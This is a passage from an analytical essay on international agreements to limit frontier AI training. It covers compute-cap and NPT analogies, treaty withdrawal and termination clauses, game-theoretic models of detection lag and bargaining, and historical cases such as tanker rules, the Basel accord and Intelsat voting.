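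Compute differs from enriched uranium in other ways too. Physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors can look for the same quantity every year, whereas the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Each new bomb also needs more enriched uranium, but a trained model can be copied within hours, so controlling training achieves little once someone has stolen or published the model.

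Inspectors also have a harder job with chips, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Counting chips therefore does not show how they are being used, and the methods for telling these uses apart are still immature.

The NPT and the superintelligence agreement also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the NPT, and North Korea signed it, withdrew and then acquired them too. Most people still consider the treaty a success because the number of nuclear powers stayed low. The superintelligence agreement assumes that a single failure could kill everyone, so it adds measures that the NPT lacks, including explicit permission to attack.

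Belfield's critics also argued that governments do not yet agree on the danger of AI, as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. He answers that the leading countries already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that more testing will supply evidence where scientists still disagree. This is only partly convincing, because governments can agree that AI helps hackers without agreeing that it might escape human control, and a hacking threat justifies much milder measures than a ban.

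The phrase "an NPT for AI" also leaves unclear who would give something up. The NPT let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them while everyone else renounced them. Belfield's chip agreement is partly similar, since countries with approved regulation could keep training frontier models and the rest would lose their supply of chips. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would require the leading countries to stop as well. Governments without frontier developers may find the cap fairer, but the two governments that have them will probably find it much less attractive.

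### Building the models together

Some proposals would pool frontier AI development. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil call for the United States and Britain to adopt national compute caps immediately, followed by a treaty. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would enforce a global cap. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) According to Scholefield and colleagues, the consortium would also be the only body allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP.

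Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which the same review describes, would create a similar joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP. It would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A shared laboratory removes one reason to race, because members no longer fear that a rival will finish first. It is also harder to negotiate than a numerical cap, because governments must agree on where to put the laboratory, who runs it, who may use its models and what happens to its income. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member, so it would be odd for most governments to want one.

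Belfield would start with a smaller group. The third international institution he proposes is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or a large technology company. That may well be true for the allies, but China may have less reason to agree, since its main rival would assemble the largest AI project in the world before offering talks.

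Part of his case is that few countries could pay for future training runs alone. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other designs focus more on how members would share the results. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and stop outsiders from undercutting them. The research group Forethought has suggested modelling a joint project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, where members' votes were weighted by their investment. This system explicitly gives the most control to the largest investors. A 2025 blueprint by Oxford researchers proposes that middle-sized economies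 develop advanced AI together to depend less on the two leading AI powers.

### How a limit would end

Most people who want a limit on training do not want it to be permanent. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The superintelligence agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and governments have strong protections against misuse.

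Finke studied when a compute limit could be raised or ended, using an agreement between China and the members of NATO as his example. He calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement for good a termination condition. He also reviewed earlier treaties, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for its own full termination, so drafters of an AI treaty who want a test for whether the danger has passed will have to devise one. Some of the treaties expire after a fixed period, such as fifteen years for the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, but mostly they set out how a single member can leave.

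Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. He ranks accuracy first, but the accurate conditions tend to be hard to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but is not tied to safety, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to advance rapidly once it does.

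Waiting for a period without AI accidents before lifting a ban has two weaknesses. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose, and a lack of accidents with weak models is poor evidence that more capable ones are safe.

Finke considers it most accurate to raise a treaty's limit only after progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope, but this is hard to turn into a test. He describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on single tasks, but nobody completed all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its limit too soon.

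He proposes postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This copies the ozone treaties, in which governments first promised research and later agreed on firm measures, but here the restrictions would apply from the first day.

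The agreement is weakest in its fifth year, when it expires unless members agree to the conditions or to an extension. A government that wants to resume training can therefore end it by refusing both, or demand concessions in return for staying. Finke mentions a possible remedy, naming a smaller group of members whose consent would be enough, but members would then have to bargain over who belongs to that group.

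Finke would also let a member leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He derives this figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members would need to be free of the agreement before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of about four months or less.

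The calculation assumes that members spot the project on the day building starts. If they notice two months later, they will still be bound for two months after the outsider is ready. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Miotti proposes six months' notice for withdrawal, and the superintelligence agreement proposes twelve. The longer period is meant for a departing member that might already own large data centres and could start racing at once. During that year, the member would have to hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines, under supervision. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. No single notice period protects members well against both outsiders and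 each other, because the first calls for a short period and the second for a long one.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to dismantle its AI industry because it has decided to leave a treaty. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 despite the threat of sanctions, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 under a clause about its "supreme interests". Miotti's text and the superintelligence agreement both contain almost the same clause.

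### What the plans say about dividing the gains

The plans are most specific about who may have chips or trade in AI products, and much less specific about how much anyone gets. For example, the superintelligence agreement lets its council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, but the article granting this power contains no rule for sharing the permitted chips among members.

| Plan | Compute limit or trigger | What a joiner receives | Division of the gains |
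|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | A promise of cooperation on sharing benefits | Left open for later talks |
| The superintelligence agreement | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 | The right to own and buy AI chips under monitoring | Partly specified: members may have chips, but the US and China control the rules and the sale of chipmaking machines |
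| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold that the institutes set | Outside checks on rivals' models | Left open, though the authors favour trade and benefit sharing as incentives |
| Trager and colleagues | Licences above 10^24 FLOP | Trade in AI products with certified countries | Partly specified: certification decides who can trade |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Scrutiny from 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Advanced chips, and help with skills and infrastructure | Partly specified: certification decides who can import chips |
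| MAGIC, in *Taking control* | Only the consortium trains above 10^24 FLOP | A place in the consortium | Partly specified: one shared body builds the largest models |

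## The view that institutions make cooperation possible

Most proposed agreements on compute call for inspectors, certificates or a governing council. Scholars known as institutionalists explain why selfish governments would want them. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) notes that states have no government above them, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Yet states sometimes negotiate arms control and tariff truces, and at other times enter arms races and trade wars. Institutionalists attribute much of the difference to what rivals can find out about one another.

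*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) is the classic statement of this view. It is about trade, money and oil at a time when American dominance of the world economy seemed to be fading. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's policy happens to suit the others, so none has to change. If every AI developer already tested its models as thoroughly as foreigners wished, for example, there would be nothing to negotiate. In cooperation, governments adjust their policies to one another, which they need to do only when those policies conflict or might conflict. The quarrels between Washington and Beijing over AI therefore do not show that cooperation is impossible.

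### Deals that fail for lack of information

Keohane borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. The owner of a used car knows whether it is defective, but a buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them, and some sales that would benefit both sides never happen.

A promise to test AI models has the same weakness. Even if country A would test its models if country B did, B cannot tell whether A's promise is sincere. B therefore offers little in return, so A has little reason to make the promise.

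Keohane argues that leaks and informal contacts help foreigners judge whether a government means what it says, though American officials often complained that leaks put them at a disadvantage. A secretive government may be sincere but unable to prove it. If Keohane is right, the more secretive side has more to gain from admitting inspectors, because other governments have less reason to trust its word alone.

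Information is one of three things that governments lack. Keohane gets the list from Ronald Coase, an economist who argued that private bargaining can solve problems such as pollution. For example, a paint factory's soot might ruin the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor dryers. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry could pay it $15,000 to stop, and both would be better off. But Coase's result requires clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, so Keohane uses Coase's argument to argue that institutions matter because they partly substitute for all three.

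This argument does not settle who pays. In the laundry example, the soot stops whether or not the factory has a right to pollute, but if the factory has that right, the laundry has to pay. Keohane observes that sovereignty in effect puts the burden on the victim. A country that fears its neighbour's untested models may therefore have to pay the neighbour for restraint.

Institutions make such bargains easier partly by grouping issues together. In a trade across issues, one ministry usually gives something up so that another can gain, and the losing ministry resists. The dispute is easier to settle when the same negotiators handle both issues. In the United States, the Commerce Department sets the chip rules while the Treasury Secretary has spoken for the AI talks, so a deal that exchanged chips for testing would have to satisfy both departments.

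Keohane also warns that weak states are the keenest to join schemes for sharing research, because they have much to gain and little to contribute, and that these schemes fail if strong states stay away. An AI testing body could easily fill up with governments that have no frontier developers to test.

### Repeated play and the detection lag

Better information changes behaviour mainly because governments will deal with each other again. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argue that cooperation is easier when the parties' interests overlap, when they expect a long future together, and when there are few enough of them that cheats can be identified and punished. A long future helps most if each side learns quickly and reliably what the other is doing.

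The testing game described at the start shows how much speed matters. In that game, a country's payoff is 5 if it skips testing while the other tests (T), 3 if both test (R) and 1 if both skip (P). In the repeated version, each country tests until it catches the other skipping, and from then on it always skips.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff received next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff next period is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A country that always tests gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A country that cheats gets T for the L periods before the other side notices and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ) today.

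Testing pays at least as well as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows the smallest discount factor that keeps both countries testing.

| Periods before the other side notices (L) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
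| 12 | 0.94 |

A government will keep testing if a payoff that arrives when the punishment starts is worth at least half as much to it as the same payoff today. The same logic would apply to two companies that agreed to pace their development.

The discount factor also reflects whether the game will continue. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will win the AI race for good within the year. If payoffs after such a win don't count, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and it will cheat if detection takes a year. If it puts the chance of an outright win at 40 per cent, the factor is 0.57 and it will cooperate. So belief in an imminent and decisive breakthrough can undo an agreement even between very patient governments. Fearon objects that patience can also make agreement harder, because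 a government that cares about the distant future may hold out longer for better terms.

### What the lag means for inspections and tests

If each period is three months, inspecting data centres every quarter keeps the detection lag to one period, while inspecting them once a year allows a lag of four. The discount factor required for cooperation rises from 0.50 per quarter with quarterly inspections to 0.84 with annual ones.

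The timing of inspections matters as well as their number. If everyone knows that inspectors come each January, a cheat can start in February. If inspectors instead have a one-in-four chance of arriving in any quarter, they still make one visit a year on average. But the required discount factor falls modestly, from 0.84 to 0.80, because some cheats lose their advantage almost at once.

Detection is also useless without a response. If a satellite spots an illegal data centre in a week but a council then argues for a year, L is a year and a week. The vetoes in the draft superintelligence agreement could make L even longer.

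If anyone can download a model, a foreign institute can check shared test results by rerunning the tests within weeks of the model's release. If the model is closed, the institute needs access from the company or has to take the home government's word. Regular joint tests create the repeated dealings that institutionalists want, but they shorten the lag in detecting cheating only if the participants can recognise it.

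That is hard when honest institutes' scores can differ as widely as they did in the network's pilot. A government that punished a rival over such a gap might be punishing it for its choice of method. Axelrod and Keohane warn that strict reciprocity can turn into a feud, and in the simple model above a single false alarm ends cooperation forever. Agreed methods reduce this danger by making a suspicious result easier to tell from an ordinary one. They probably help more with this than faster tests would.

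### Retaliation, reputation and habit

Governments sometimes keep a rule even when breaking it would benefit them on the issue at hand, because breaking it could hurt them on other issues the rules cover. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. The government would like to help them, but a quota would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade pact of the time, and make it harder to open foreign markets for its semiconductors.

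Retaliation is still a weak guarantee. It harms the government that carries it out, and each victim of a small violation would rather let others retaliate. When Keohane wrote, governments had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect.

He puts more weight on reputation, because a bad one harms only the party that cheats. Governments that expect to need more agreements have reason to look trustworthy. But reputation works only if others can see the violation, so it gives little protection against secret training runs. It should work better for public promises, such as a commitment to let a foreign institute test a model by a certain date.

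Institutions are also easier to keep than to create. Starting one takes unusual effort, often by a dominant country or after a crisis, as when the oil shock of the 1970s led to the International Energy Agency. Once an institution exists, officials know their counterparts, the rules are in place, and repairing it takes less effort than replacing it. Keohane used this argument to explain why the trade and monetary bodies survived the decline of American dominance. It would also explain why the network of AI institutes carried on after the United States sat out a joint test, although survival is a low standard for a body that requires so little of its members.

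### Fitting the design to the problem

If governments build institutions to solve problems, they should build different institutions for different problems. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) developed this idea in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They examine five features: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the institution covers), centralisation (how much a central body does), control (how members make decisions) and flexibility (how easily the arrangement can change).

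They relate these features to the temptation to cheat, disputes over who gets what, the number of parties and their relative weight, and uncertainty about what other governments are doing, what they want or how the world works. The table gives some of their conjectures and applies them to the two kinds of AI agreement.

| Feature | Conjecture | A testing network | A compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
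| Membership | Narrower if cheating is tempting or members' aims are unclear | Open to any country that will use the common methods | Limited to countries that accept inspection |
| Scope | Wider if cheating is tempting or shares are in dispute | Testing methods | Compute, with chip sales and trade attached |
| Centralisation | Greater if conduct is hard to observe or cheating is tempting | A coordinator and shared software | A permanent inspectorate |
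| Control | More for members that contribute more; less for each one as numbers grow | More influence for institutes that build the tools | Most influence for the United States and China |
| Flexibility | Greater if the future is uncertain; less with many members | Frequent changes of method | Adjustable limits, review dates and a way out |

The drafts for a compute cap fit these conjectures quite well. Examples include the superintelligence agreement's central inspectors and two-country council, and Finke's five-year limit. But because researchers wrote them, the drafts are weak evidence of what governments would choose.

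Excluding likely cheats is less effective for a compute cap than for a trade pact. A country kept out of a trade pact loses its benefits, but a country outside a compute cap is still safer because of other countries' restraint, and it can build the forbidden model itself. Exclusion therefore works only if members get something outsiders cannot, which is why Belfield and the superintelligence agreement both tie membership to chips.

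The testing network fits the theory less well. If its members only want comparable scores, they should welcome any competent institute, yet China is absent. Koremenos and colleagues could answer that members are unsure of China's aims, and that this uncertainty favours a narrow group. That may be true, but the method is weak here because two of its conjectures point in opposite directions and it has no way to weigh them. Keohane himself warned in 1984 against assuming that an institution arose because of the job it turned out to do.

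### Tankers and the choice of rule

The best evidence that treaty design matters comes from oil tankers. Crews used to fill empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and later pump it overboard along with the leftover oil. Governments first tried to limit how much oil a ship could discharge. In the 1970s they added equipment rules that required many tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks or to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil.

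Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, compared the discharge limits with the equipment rules. Tanker operators often broke the discharge limits, but almost all installed the required equipment, even though separate ballast tanks were expensive and earned them nothing. Inspectors rarely saw discharges, which happened far out at sea, but the shipyard, the insurer and any official who boarded in port could easily see that a tank was missing. Governments could also detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which cost its owner far more than the small fines for illegal discharges. In the formula's terms, the equipment rules shortened L and lowered the payoff from cheating.

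This is a strong test because the same industry faced both rules, under largely the same governments, and behaved differently under each.

A duty to declare large data centres and admit inspectors is closer to the equipment rules. A duty to test a model thoroughly is closer to the discharge limits, since a company can test badly in private. Drafters could make testing more visible by requiring an outside institute to run certain tests before release. Compute rules are still weaker than the equipment rules in two ways. Separate ballast tanks reduce a tanker's pollution on every voyage, but declaring a chip doesn't prevent a company from using it to train a forbidden model. Tankers also have to enter foreign ports, where other governments can detain them, while data centres stay in one country.

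### Do states sign only what they would do anyway?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) mostly answer no to the question in their title, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argue that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They call the size of the change that a treaty requires its depth. Deep treaties offer larger gains but also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishment.

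The repeated game shows why. Suppose a deeper testing agreement raises the payoff from mutual testing from 3 to 4 and the payoff from cheating from 5 to 9, while P stays at 1. The right-hand side of the condition then rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.85 could sustain the shallow agreement with a detection lag of four periods, but could sustain the deep one only with a lag of two periods or less, even though both would gain more from it.

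This is a serious problem for anyone who cites compliance with existing AI agreements. The Bletchley and network promises are so loose that keeping all of them would be almost no evidence that institutions make cooperation possible.

The tanker case gives institutionalists a good reply. Ships met the expensive equipment rules but ignored the discharge limits, which is hard to explain if governments simply sign what suits them. The design of the rules affected compliance after governments had signed. Downs and his co-authors can rightly answer that port detention is the kind of punishment they have in mind. Accepting this concedes less than it seems to, because Keohane never argued that states comply out of goodwill. In *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, Keohane (2002) again names reciprocity, including threats of retaliation, and reputation as the main guarantors of compliance.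 The criticism is stronger against scholars who thought treaties could largely do without enforcement.

Another reply is that states can choose an institution and still find that it constrains them later. Martin and Simmons recommend studying institutions both as choices and as constraints, and cite a 1950s study of Dutch colonial policy. When the Netherlands defied the UN Security Council, it alerted powerful outside critics, who joined domestic groups in pressing for decolonisation. Keohane acknowledges that *After Hegemony* left out domestic politics to keep the theory simple. A published test result could create similar pressure at home if it gave legislators or courts grounds to act against a developer that their own government preferred to protect.

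Shallow agreements may also lead to deeper ones, as Belfield hopes will happen with his AI agency. The evidence from AI is mixed, since the network has made progress on common methods but no government has yet agreed to let a shared test result delay a release.

### The record across many treaties

A single well-chosen case cannot show how treaties usually perform. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the quantitative research. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 were good enough to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers.

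Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but most treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security did not. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no measurable progress in any of the latter five areas. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the effects that treaties did have to socialisation and changing norms rather than to slower legal processes.

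They also looked for features of treaty design that governments could change to improve results. Of the four they considered, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to improve treaties outside trade and finance. In the abstract, they write that enforcement has the potential to improve treaties, but in the statement of significance they list treaties with enforcement mechanisms among the exceptions to the general failure. The abstract's wording is safer. Governments do not add penalties to treaties at random, so treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in other ways.

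Institutionalists can read the synthesis's result on trade, one of Keohane's main subjects, as success where their theory most expects it. Trading partners deal with each other every day, can see a new tariff at once, and can respond with one of their own. The same reasoning suggests that a compute cap would be less likely to succeed, because it would concern security and conduct that rivals keep secret.

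Averages can also hide good rules. The oil rules that Mitchell studied were part of one international effort, in which one approach worked and another did not. A single score for the whole effort would have hidden that difference, which was the most useful finding. The 53 treaties studied are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers could include only those whose effects someone had measured.

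Enforcement can also take milder forms than fines or force. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a related review, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside legal penalties and monetary fines. By that broad definition, an AI institute that publicly reported a developer's refusal to submit a model for testing would be enforcing a rule. Such reports could help a testing agreement, because companies and governments want customers to trust their models. They would do much less to stop a government that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military advantage.

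## The view that power decides who gets what

In Keohane's example, the factory and the laundry can agree to stop the soot whichever of them has the legal right, but that right decides who pays. Stephen Krasner thought scholars had concentrated on how parties reach agreement and neglected who gets what. In *Global Communications and National Power*, he argues that governments negotiating over communications mostly knew how to reach the Pareto frontier. They disagreed about which point on it to choose, and the outcome depended mainly on their relative power.

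### What Krasner found in communications

Krasner compared cross-border radio broadcasting, remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), the allocation of radio frequencies, and telecommunications such as telephone and telegraph services. Governments had agreed on rules for frequencies and telecommunications but not for broadcasting or remote sensing.

In broadcasting and remote sensing, governments disagreed about basic principles. Some believed a country should be able to refuse foreign broadcasts or satellite photography of its territory, while others believed information should flow freely. Power was also very unequal. A country with satellites could photograph any other country without permission, and the other country could not stop it. The stronger states had little reason to negotiate, and Krasner found that they did as they pleased.

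Frequencies are different because even the most powerful country needs some cooperation from the others. If two countries' transmitters use the same frequency, they interfere with each other and both countries lose. Krasner argues that before the 1970s this was close to a pure coordination problem, and governments argued little over it. New technology then created more disputes. Many communications satellites use the geostationary orbit, a ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth, and the ring has limited room. Countries that could launch satellites wanted places to go to whoever was ready to use them, while many poorer countries wanted places reserved until they could afford a satellite.

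Telecommunications followed a similar course about a decade later. Krasner attributes the new arrangements to shifts in power and interests caused by new technology, and he finds that the old rules did little to hold back the change. Cowhey, in *The international telecommunications regime*, instead attributes the old rules to experts' belief that national monopolies should supply telephone services and run international calls jointly, and to domestic politics, which gave governments strong reasons to agree. New technology could have changed both the experts' beliefs and the balance of power, so telecommunications is weaker evidence for Krasner's view than remote sensing, where governments never shared a belief about the right rules.

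Frontier AI has some of both patterns. A country whose companies lead the field can let them release a model to most of the world without foreign consent, much as a country with satellites could once photograph the world from orbit. Krasner's findings suggest that rules on such releases will be hard to get. The testing network looks more like frequency allocation before the 1970s, since its members need common methods and nothing expensive yet depends on which methods they choose.

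### Three uses of power

According to *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), Krasner names three ways a state can use power to get the agreement it prefers. The state can decide who takes part, set the rules of the negotiation, or change what the other side stands to gain or lose.

Deciding who takes part is the least visible of these, because an absent country cannot propose its own standard and the others never have to reject it. The "like-minded" governments at Bletchley wrote their testing plan without China, and the draft superintelligence agreement would give votes only to the United States and China.

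The rules include who moves first. In the standards game from the first section, A can adopt its own standard before talks begin. B then gets 2 by following and 1 by refusing, so it follows. This works only if B believes A will not change its mind. A law makes that more believable than a negotiating position does, which gives some advantage to governments that regulate early, as the EU did with its AI Act.

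A powerful state can also change the payoffs. Suppose A announces a penalty, such as controls on chip exports, that lowers B's payoff by 4 whenever B uses its own standard. If each country keeps its own standard, B now gets −3 instead of 1. If both use B's standard, B gets 0 instead of 4. B therefore does better with A's standard whatever A does, and the two settle on it, with payoffs of 4 for A and 2 for B. A never has to impose the penalty, so anyone who looked only at the result would think the two countries had freely adopted a common standard.

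Krasner accepts that institutions are useful, since everyone's radios would work worse without agreed frequencies. He argues that governments have rules because they need them, but that power explains most of what the rules contain.

### What it is worth to walk away

A state can also get better terms by needing the agreement less. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, shows how much better those terms would be.

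Suppose a stronger and a weaker country can share benefits worth 100 if they reach an agreement on AI. Without one, the stronger country gets 40 and the weaker gets 10. Nash set out several conditions for a reasonable split, including that the parties leave no benefits unclaimed and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that the only rule meeting all his conditions is to pick the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is measured against what it would get without an agreement.

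If the stronger country gets x, the weaker gets 100 − x, and the product is:

(x − 40) × (100 − x − 10) = (x − 40)(90 − x)

The two brackets always add up to 50, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting x − 40 = 90 − x gives x = 65, so the stronger country gets 65 and the weaker gets 35. Each receives its outside option plus half of the 50 that the agreement adds.

If the stronger country cuts the weaker one's outside option from 10 to 0, perhaps by persuading other suppliers not to deal with it, the agreement now adds 60 and the split becomes 70 and 30. The stronger country gains 5 without making anything new, so it would give up as much as 5 to bring this about. It could get the same split by instead raising its own outside option from 40 to 50, for example by improving its defences against foreign hackers. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, part of an economics textbook,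 applies similar reasoning to a worker who could find a better job elsewhere.

A better outside option can bring a country better terms, but a good enough one can prevent an agreement altogether. Suppose the stronger country values no deal at 95, because it expects its lead in AI to decide most of what happens afterwards, while the weaker country still values no deal at 10. Together they need at least 105 but have only 100 to share, so no split satisfies both, even if neither side bluffs or expects the other to cheat.

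| Stronger country's outside option | Weaker country's outside option | What a deal adds | Stronger gets | Weaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 95 | 10 | −5 | 95 (no deal) | 10 (no deal) |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 | 92.5 | 7.5 |

In the row with outside options of 95 and 0, the stronger country responds to the deadlock by cutting the weaker one's outside option to 0. A deal becomes possible again, but the weaker country gets 2.5, down from the 10 it had before negotiations began.

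In the bottom row, both governments have instead come to see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous, so having no deal is worth 10 less to each of them. This also makes a deal possible, so evidence of a shared danger could allow an agreement that confidence in a lead had ruled out. The terms would not be much fairer, because the gap between the two outside options is as wide as it was in the deadlock.

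These numbers indicate only direction. Nash assumed that both sides know each other's outside options and that the deal, once made, will hold. But governments bluff about their outside options, and nobody knows what a lead in AI will be worth in five years. The calculation also doesn't cover governments that care how much their rivals gain.

### Joining because the old arrangement has gone

*Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) argues that a government can sign a treaty voluntarily and still lose heavily compared with the time before the agreement existed. The losers stay because leaving would not bring the old arrangement back. The winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they would keep benefiting from the agreement even if the losers left.

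Gruber's two main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada already had a free trade agreement when their talks with Mexico began, so Mexico could not return to a North America where neither country had special access to the other's market. It could either join them or compete from outside.

Unlike the penalty in the standards game, this requires no threat. The founders may not care whether the others join. Their agreement lowers the value of staying out, from 10 to 0 in the table, so the outsider accepts 2.5. Richard Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised its new explanation of why states join such institutions, but disagreed with Gruber about why the institutions had grown in number and strength.

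Trager's trade rule and Belfield's chip agreement would both work this way on third countries, because each puts uncertified countries at a disadvantage. A government without frontier developers might prefer today's rules to either plan and still apply for a certificate right away. Wide membership would therefore be poor evidence that the members had gained.

Go-it-alone power applies much less well between the United States and China, because it requires an agreement's founders to benefit whether or not others take part. Two allies can gain from free trade without a third country, but a limit on American training runs gives the United States little protection if Chinese companies keep training larger models. Gruber's argument therefore helps explain how two leading powers could draw in everyone else, but not how they would reach an agreement with each other.

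### The Basel accord

The Basel accord of 1988 required international banks to have capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Under this rule, a bank with $4 billion of capital could make at most $50 billion of ordinary business loans. If it was already lending $100 billion, it had to raise another $4 billion or halve its lending.

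Institutionalists explain such an accord by saying that everyone gains from it. Countries face the same incentives over bank capital as they do in the testing game. One bank's failure can spread to others abroad, but a country that tightens its capital rules alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) reject that explanation and argue that American policymakers were trying to solve a political problem at home. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, but the banks feared losing business to Japanese competitors that held less. An international standard would impose the cost on the Japanese banks too. In their view, the United States used the accord to shift income from Japanese to American banks, and it offered no joint gains.

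Oatley and Nabors say governments reached agreement only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to eliminate the existing regulatory arrangement. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common capital standard, which raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan could no longer count on keeping both its old rules and its banks' access to those cities. It did win a concession that let banks count up to 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which helped Japanese banks because they had large gains of this kind.

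The account of the pressure is more convincing than the claim that only the Americans gained. Other countries, and perhaps Japan itself, had reason to want safer Japanese banks. A rule can reduce a shared danger and also move income towards the country that proposed it. Evidence about what Washington wanted cannot show how much safer the banking system became. An AI testing standard that American developers already met and their foreign competitors did not would raise the same problem.

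### Votes in Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, quantified its members' power. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how it worked.

The United States began with most of the advantages. It had a large technological lead, and Comsat, a company created by Congress in 1962, had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

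In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and MacAskill and Hadshar say this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. But reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent leaves only 49.9. A starting share of 61 per cent would leave 50.6, so the 60.1 may be a mistake.

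Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply all the extra votes, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, which may mean that they agreed or that those in the minority knew they would be outvoted.

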